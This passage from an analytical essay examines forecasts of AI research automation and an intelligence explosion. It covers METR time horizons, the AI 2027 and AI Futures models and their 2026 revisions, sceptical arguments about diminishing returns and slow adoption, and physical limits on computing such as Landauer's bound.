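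| Time horizon assumed to be enough | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 67 months |

The dates run from mid-2027 to mid-2032, and every one of them is consistent with the same measured starting point.

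The forecast is also uncertain because the doubling time may not stay constant. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, AI would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours in 17 months instead of 22, and an infinite one after 36 months. Forecasters call such growth superexponential, and it was important in the modelling behind *AI 2027*.

### The 2027 scenario and its critics

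*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its coding early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their medians were somewhat later. Their probabilities had a long tail of later dates, so they thought human-level AI would probably arrive after 2027.

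The best-known criticism of the underlying model came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal. Many of the simulations assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the last. Titotal objected that neither the data nor any good theory supported this curve, that many other curves fitted the same few data points, and that the assumption gave nearly the same forecast however capable AI was at the start. For example, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second.

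Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded some mistakes but defended the upward bend. They argued that AI able to do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would have to become infinite at some finite date. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show that it is already bending or that 10 percent is the right amount.

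In August 2025, GPT-5 reached a time horizon of only 25 minutes at 80 percent success. A commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which projected four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months later than projected.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with one that projects the growth of effective compute and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder would need. In the original version of the new model, a forecaster chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would have, and the trend in time horizons then gave the effective compute at which AI would reach it.

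The next component is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Once coding is automated, a company is limited by how much compute it has for experiments and how well it uses that compute. In the model, AI's research taste improves with effective compute until it is better than that of the best human researchers.

These parts form a feedback loop. AI that codes faster and chooses better experiments raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which makes the next AI better at both. Diminishing returns weaken the loop. If each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of research taste, taste alone can sustain acceleration when m is greater than β. This is the same condition as a returns ratio above 1, with m in place of λ. With Lifland's early parameters, the condition held in 38 percent of simulations, and the median simulation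 took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was two years.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revises the group's earlier model. It adds the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast transitions less likely in the model. It also introduces two alternatives to time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. The group prefers uplift because it is easier to say how large a speed-up an Automated Coder would bring than how long a task it could do.

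A simplified version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the speed-up multiplier minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The multiplier minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The twofold estimate was mostly a judgement. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up, which would move the date to September 2027. METR had measured a multiplier as low as 1.04, which would move it to the spring of 2030, though METR thought its result was too low.

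Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were encouraged that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the uncertain inputs to all three estimates.

A forecast of very powerful AI by the mid-2030s doesn't depend on the most speculative parts of the 33-parameter AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and assumes neither fully automated coding nor superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. The simpler model still extrapolates current growth in computing power and algorithms, so it would fail if either stalled.

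### How the forecasts have moved

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder about 2031, superintelligence about 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
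| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

In December 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before full automation. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one had.

In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates closer to the present again, based partly on data from METR's revised tasks, results for new models, and a faster estimated doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive that he made a more subjective change, reducing the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

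The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Lifland's 80 percent interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Less than three months after giving that interval, he expected the more demanding SAR to arrive in 2027.

### The November update

Lifland and his co-authors say the biggest single reason for this change was a METR report on Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

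They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
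| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, and several of the methods leave out further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates earlier. This is the strongest part of the case because, if the estimates of recent trends are right, a SAR in 2027 or 2028 no longer requires a sudden break from those trends.

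Most of the inputs, however, come from one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR has misread Anthropic's progress, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Davidson's model also puts superintelligence about a year away only by assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which is part of what is in dispute.

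Another problem with the February 2027 date is that it relies only on simulations that match METR's reported speed-up, which the model gave less than a 4 percent chance. Keeping only those simulations assumes that something unlikely happened, but the report could be mistaken or the model could be wrong. Suppose METR's method would report so large a speed-up half the time when it was real and one time in twenty when it was not. Someone who initially thought there was a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up should then, after seeing the report, put the chance that it was real at about 30 percent. These error rates are invented, but they show that a surprising report need not be conclusive.

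The group suspects that the model was wrong but could not reach firm conclusions about where. That is a good reason to give up the 4 percent, and also to distrust the remaining simulations, which come from the same model. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This fits badly with the evaluations that METR's staff judged useless, although METR tested public models and Anthropic has stronger ones in-house.

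### Responsive to evidence, or unconstrained by it?

The group has made five forecasts in under twenty months, which could mean that it follows the evidence closely or that its method allows almost any date. Some of its record supports the first explanation, since its forecasts have moved in both directions and it publishes its probabilities in enough detail for others to score them. Readers know about the failed 4 percent forecast because the group reported it.

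However, all three revisions in 2026 moved towards earlier dates. Forecasters who use evidence fully should not be able to guess the direction of their next revision, so a run of moves in one direction can be a sign of reacting too slowly, though three revisions are too few to establish a pattern. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that many of the people who changed their minds in November should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace. He nevertheless thinks the AI Futures Project has gone too far, and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

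Forecasters can also overreact to new results. In early 2026 one forecaster gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by the same forecaster, concluded that the estimate had been too low. METR's November figure was about 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose, but the original forecast seems to have been close.

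Evidence constrains some parts of these forecasts much better than others. Doubling times and benchmark scores are measured, and the forecasts changed when they did. The time horizon or level of research taste at which AI could replace a company's researchers is still a judgement, so Kokotajlo could cut his time horizon requirement from three years to one without contradicting any data. The measurements support the claim that AI is improving quickly enough to make a SAR in 2027 a serious possibility. Whether it is more likely than not depends on how much more capable AI must become to be a SAR, which nobody has measured.

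## The case that progress will stay gradual

Some sceptics think human-level AI is far off or impossible. A stronger sceptical argument is that even if AI matches human researchers, perhaps soon, progress would not then keep accelerating. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only how fast their intelligence would grow afterwards.

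"Gradual" progress can still be fast. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He contrasts this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. A good argument against Bostrom's model may not count against the slower growth.

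### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof falls on those who claim that growth will accelerate over many orders of magnitude. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability and needs strong evidence. As a cautionary example, he cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated population growth to infinity by 2026, but the projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

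Commenting on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that world output has grown hyperbolically over the long run, as Roodman's equation describes, so expecting the pattern to continue is not extraordinary. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, whose author gives about 60 percent odds to explosive growth, likewise argues that an explosion follows if the trends behind AI continue at anything like current rates. The population example is a fair answer to both. Output has also stopped following its hyperbolic curve, because the world economy has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the two decades before.

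But a weaker claim needs less evidence. Thorstad's opponent has to show that machines will exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. The commenter wanted to defend only the weaker claim that AI will supply orders of magnitude more research labour than people do.

Another commenter asked why the growth has to be sustained if a few days of it might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Whether that comparison holds depends on how much the burst achieves. Even with a returns ratio of 0.8, an eightfold jump in the pace of software progress would raise efficiency more than 30,000-fold before it faded.

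Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it.

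He is right about that, but the growth equation already includes this difficulty as β. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, and Thorstad's main example from computing suggests that it need not be. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If AI software gave similar returns, progress would accelerate sharply once AI did the research.

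Ideas have become harder to find for both chips and corn, but corn falls on the other side of the threshold. *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*, a review of the evidence from New Things Under the Sun, reports that research effort on corn grew at least sixfold without making yields grow any faster. American corn yields roughly doubled over the same decades, which implies a returns ratio of about 0.4 at most. For cotton and wheat, there were long periods when constant research effort kept yields growing steadily, so ideas in those fields were not getting harder to find during those periods.

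Bottlenecks are the third reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, because tenfold faster AI research would still fit a decade of progress into a year. If engineers could speed up all but 1 percent of the work without limit, the cap would be a hundredfold.

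The size of the resistant part is therefore crucial. OpenAI noted in September 2026 that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort as automation proceeds. Compute for experiments is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck, and how much it limits progress depends on σ, the ease with which better thinking can replace it. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the resistance is spread throughout the process, and that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste. On that view, each round of improvement loses some of its potential gain, though no single obstacle stops the loop.

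Thorstad also appeals to physical constraints. The smallest transistors he cites are about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Constraints like these guarantee that growth will slow eventually, but it could slow before or after AI becomes far more capable than people.

The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

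This objection is the weakest of the five, because whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible metric that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizons, which appeared the year after his paper, are one. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain on its capability index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other. The objection's remaining point is that companies achieved this progress with exponentially growing amounts of compute, which a software-only explosion would have to do without.

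### Naam's estimate

Thorstad argues that feedback from AI to AI research will be too weak, but he doesn't estimate by how much. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to eventually develop its successors without human help, and thinks it is already superhuman in games and becoming so in formal mathematics. But he claims that even full automation would not produce a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

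Suppose we measure the loop's strength by how much further progress each unit of progress generates. At a strength of 1, each improvement leads to another just as large, and progress continues without outside input. A loop five times too weak has a strength of 0.2, so one unit of progress generates 0.2 more, which generates 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. At a tenth of the required strength, the total is 1.11. Self-improvement would therefore add 11 to 25 percent to the progress that people, money and chips were already producing.

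Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's data about its own research. In his follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he recalls that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (chunks of text that a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. He also cites the short length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably finish alone, and an Anthropic graph in which AI led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

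The comparison of tokens with experiments is better evidence about the limits on experiments than about how much an additional AI researcher would help. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times more tokens, which seems to count heavily against rapid progress. But the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that OpenAI's median researcher was using coding agents only sparingly at the start of the year, so even a 124-fold increase may not amount to much use. OpenAI also cautioned that the availability of compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments run.

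Naam calls the five-to-tenfold figure a tentative calibration. The model by Cunningham and colleagues can be used to check which inputs would produce a shortfall of that size. In the model, progress becomes self-sustaining when research effort rises by at least about 15 percent per point on the capability index, or about 7 percent under the faster estimate of efficiency growth.

OpenAI's experiments can serve as a crude measure of research effort. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the index rose about 11 points in the eight months covered by the token figure, December to mid-August. If the 1.6-fold rise in experiments covers the same months, it accompanied that 11-point gain. The same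 report gives Epoch AI's own estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Measure of research effort | Rise per index point | Loop too weak by, if efficiency triples yearly | Loop too weak by, if efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | 9% | About 1.7 times | Strong enough |
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 4% | About 3.5 times | About 1.7 times |
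| Value needed to match Naam's estimate | 1.5–3% | 5–10 times | 2.5–5 times |

The result depends most on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. Estimates of this increase vary about sixfold, while switching between the two rates of efficiency growth changes the result about twofold. Staff reports probably overstate the increase. Counting experiments probably understates it, because a better-chosen experiment counts the same as a poor one. Naam's range is more pessimistic than either. It is a reasonable guess for someone who thinks most of what agents do adds little to research, but the shortfall could be much smaller, and the most generous figures imply none.

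Any such estimate also describes AI at one moment. Naam's data ended in August, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. Naam says that the calculation needs updating as the data change and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Would a million AI researchers help?

Full automation would give a company far more researchers than it has now, so a loop that is weak today might become strong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this case in a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about fifty times as much in a week as a human,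 because AI already works about ten times as fast and can work around the clock.

In a follow-up essay, Naam questions how much these extra researchers would discover. In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, whereas Jones's reasoning about duplicated work implies a λ of at most 1. Naam finds much lower returns in experiments with groups of AI agents. He reports that on hard problems the gains from adding agents are logarithmic at best, so each tenfold increase in agents brings the same small improvement as the last, or a smaller one.

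Naam's most important empirical claim is that returns to research labour are logarithmic. If he is right, the software loop cannot sustain itself, however many agents a company runs. But the experiments may not be a good guide to a laboratory, because they test how much additional agents help with a given hard problem, whereas a company developing AI has thousands of separate problems and can give each to a different group. Naam accepts that additional agents are useful for solving many problems faster. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but the number of agents alone doesn't show what a thousand would have achieved.

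Patel's comparison with mathematics also leaves out experiments. A proof needs none, but a new training method may need weeks of computing before anyone knows whether it works. Fifty times the labour would produce fifty times the progress only if labour were the main constraint.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Adoption is usually the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took roughly forty years to reorganise production around electric power.

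Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes a similar argument about weak links in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials. Garicano still expects AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution, so it is consistent to expect both slow adoption and very large effects.

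Narayanan restated the view in a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what could cause one. The framework therefore describes what happens if there is no intelligence explosion, and can't be evidence that there won't be one. He also claimed that even if AI improves itself, no milestone that a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work.

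Events so far fit this account. In July 2026 Smith observed in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AI had just disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, while long-distance trucking employed slightly more Americans than a decade earlier and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. His November essay gives a reason not to extrapolate from these small economic effects. Technologies such as electrification had little effect until they became useful enough to adopt, and then quickly raised productivity wherever firms adopted them.

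Slow adoption also does little to hold back the software feedback loop, because AI companies are the first to use their own systems. In mid-August OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human researcher, and by October the figure was 5.7. This change didn't require regulatory approval or clinical trials. Slow adoption elsewhere matters more for the feedback loops that involve chip factories, and for the revenue that pays for computing power. A SAR could still happen even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about offices and hospitals.

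### What events have tested

It is no longer true that progress shows no sign of acceleration, as a sceptical paper reported in December 2025 and Naam still held in September 2026. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the uncertainty range at about 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence from OpenAI is weaker, because its figure of 16.4 index points a year is only about a sixth higher than Epoch AI's 14.

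METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the acceleration it found, but sceptics have offered other explanations. The economist Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists several, including a one-time jump, a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, and companies optimising for the benchmarks. Hanson does not take the measured gains at face value. *Iron Makes Iron*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, mentions critics who observe that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If companies were optimising for the benchmarks, real progress may have sped up less than the scores did, or not at all, whereas the other explanations accept that progress sped up.

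The argument from diminishing returns concerns how much progress a given amount of effort produces, so faster progress doesn't refute it. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, and that a company quadruples its research effort and then holds it constant. Efficiency at first grows about three times as fast as before. Each doubling of efficiency then halves the growth rate, so growth returns to its old pace after about 1.6 doublings. Anyone who measured progress just after the increase would see a sharp acceleration, even though returns were diminishing throughout.

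Real data show something like this combination. Smith reports that Garicano and the economist Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated while each unit of progress required more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Thorstad's argument is also consistent with the acceleration, since he grants that research often speeds up in its early stages and maintains only that growth will fall later.

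This makes the argument hard to refute but also limits what it shows. A slowdown that will come "later" could come before AI surpasses human researchers or long after. Thorstad's reasons therefore count heavily against endless growth, but much less against several years of very fast progress.

The more decisive claims are still untested. No company has reached the point where AI does all the research, so nobody knows whether the returns ratio would then be below 1. Nobody has seen how fast firms would adopt AI that was expert at everything, either. The most direct evidence against the sceptics would be progress that kept accelerating at a company whose computing power and staff had stopped growing. The leading companies can't yet provide that evidence, because their computing power is still growing fast.

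## What physical limits say about ceilings and dates

AI companies can keep adding computing power only while chips improve, or while somebody can build, power and pay for more of them. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued that this growth was about to hit physical limits, and he called superintelligence "a fantasy". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do everything people can. Dettmers had developed widely used methods for running AI models with less precise numbers, and his essay goes into more detail about hardware than most writing on either side of the debate.

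### Dettmers's argument

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic with them. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help less with fetching, where Dettmers says the resources needed rise with the square of the distance. Processors therefore keep a little fast memory next to the arithmetic units and more memory further away, which is slower even when it uses the same technology. Memory already fills most of a modern chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

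Dettmers also thinks engineers have used up the easy gains. He writes that GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from features manufacturers could add only once. One example is lower precision, since a chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 can move twice as many numbers with the same memory traffic. Manufacturers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and Dettmers's research suggests that further changes will bring trade-offs, such as using less memory but running more slowly. Better connections between the chips in a data centre could still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

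Dettmers's deadline combines this with the diminishing returns that Thorstad also cites, where each equal step of improvement takes several times the resources of the one before. Companies could take these steps at a fairly steady cost while chips improved exponentially, but without better chips the cost grows exponentially. Dettmers concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". A superintelligence trying to improve itself would also need exponentially more resources. He thinks it would also find little to improve, because transformers, the type of neural network behind current models, are already close to the physical optimum.

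The argument about moving data is sound, but it doesn't show how far today's systems are from the best possible ones. Dettmers asserts that transformers are close to the best possible but doesn't calculate how close. The human brain gives reason to doubt this, because it runs on about 20 watts, while a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Dettmers argues that human brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a larger one, but that limit doesn't apply to data centres.

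Dan Fu, a computer scientist who works on chip efficiency at Together AI, published a reply within days. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu argued that large training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Fu added that models lag behind hardware, since companies had trained 2025's models on older chips and had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 new ones.

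Low utilisation leaves less room for improvement than it seems to. Going from 20 to 100 percent would multiply training compute by five, about as much as the industry has increased it every year since 2020. Engineers are also unlikely to reach 100 percent, because chips spend much of their idle time waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes. Fu's point about lagging models is a better answer to a forecast of one or two years, because it implies that improvements from existing hardware had yet to appear. The two met in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where they agreed that AI agents were already very useful but disagreed about how much further the hardware could take AI.

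### The forecast after a year

The earlier of Dettmers's two dates has passed, and computing power is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. But nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One-off features would also produce a single large jump, so the figure doesn't show that the next generation will bring another.

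How well chips run AI agents is a more direct test of the argument about moving data, because it depends on memory and on communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The industry therefore improved fastest at roughly what Dettmers considers the bottleneck. He had allowed for such gains until 2026 or 2027, so they would be stronger evidence against his argument if they continued into 2028.

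The cost of getting a given result from AI has fallen much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. On a logarithmic scale, a 49 percent annual improvement in chips accounts for less than a fifth of even the ninefold fall. Much of the rest presumably came from better software and smaller models, which limits on chips don't directly constrain.

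Data centres are also still growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the current record, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by July 2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use.

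These figures refute the one-year version of the forecast, but the two-year version runs until December 2027. They also cover chips and buildings better than training, because companies no longer reveal much about their training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI could estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, dates from 2025, so outsiders can't confirm that training runs in 2026 grew as fast as the chip supply allowed.

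### Landauer's limit

Even if Dettmers is wrong about the date, there must be a limit somewhere. The best-known one comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

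*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to calculate a limit on the efficiency of AI chips. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases at least 8. The note rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, giving a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so the limit is about 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

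Physics sets only the minimum energy per erasure. The figure of ten erasures per operation is an estimate, and if the true number were a hundred, the room for improvement would shrink tenfold. The limit on improvement could also be too low, because it doesn't apply to reversible computing, in which a machine keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so doesn't need to erase anything. But Landauer's formula leaves out the energy that real chips use to move data, so engineers may never get near the limit. Davidson and his co-authors cite an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology has room for only about a 200-fold improvement. Further gains would require technology that nobody has developed yet.

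Converting either number into a date requires a rate of improvement. OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled their electrical power each year from 2023 to 2025, while their computing power roughly quadrupled, so computing per watt rose by about a third a year. At that rate, chips would use up the 200-fold improvement in about 18 years and reach Landauer's limit in about 50. Both dates would be earlier if AI designed chips much faster than people do, but the forecasters disagree about whether it will.

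### How high the ceilings are

Davidson and colleagues add up the room for growth in each of the feedback loops through which AI could improve AI:

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 (range 9–17) | Judgement, starting from a comparison with the human brain |
| Chip technology | About 6 | Landauer's limit and an estimate of erasures per operation |
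| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | Available sunlight and a judgement about AI's share of electricity |
| Chip production in space | About 9 more | The total energy output of the Sun |

Software improvements alone could then multiply effective compute by 10¹³, software and chip technology together by 10¹⁹, and all Earth-based improvements combined by 10²⁴. Capturing all the Sun's energy would raise that factor to 10³³.

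Of the estimates that matter in the near term, the one for software is the largest and has the least basis in physics. It starts from the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns. The note, published in February 2025, projected that OpenAI would use about 10²⁹ operations to train GPT-6. If GPT-6's computations were about as useful as a person's, the brain would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6, which leaves room for software to improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

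Davidson and colleagues then add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study and often learn from poor material, and evolution built brains by blind search within biological constraints. These are good reasons to think software could beat the brain, but they don't imply any particular number. The starting gap is also uncertain. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and if a model trained with that much computation were as capable as a person, the gap would be less than three orders of magnitude instead of five.

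Taken literally, an improvement of 13 orders of magnitude would let a company train the projected GPT-6 with 10¹⁶ operations, which a single H100 could perform in about ten seconds. No known physical law rules this out, but nobody has shown that it is possible. The software figure is best read as a guess that the ceiling is very high.

The production figures also mix physics and judgement. When the note appeared, AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. Tens of gigawatts already amount to roughly 1 percent of world electricity, so a good part of that increase may already have happened. They then suppose that solar power on Earth could increase energy capture 3,000-fold, which would mean covering a large part of the planet with panels. The Sun's output has been measured, but whether anyone could or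 would capture all of it is a matter of judgement.

Ceilings this high rule out infinite growth without favouring either side on speed. Thirteen orders of magnitude are about 43 doublings. Suppose that software efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research:

| Returns to research | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|
| λ = 1.2, β = 1 | Under 4 years |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | About 22 years |
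| λ = 0.8, β = 1 | About 1,300 years |

All three paths have the same ceiling, so a limit would settle the dispute only if it were close to present abilities, as Dettmers claims. But estimates based on physics put it much further away, and it would still be far away if they were wrong by several orders of magnitude. The millionfold increase in effective compute that Greenblatt considered would use only six of the thirteen orders of magnitude before that limit.

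### A cap on the speed of improvement

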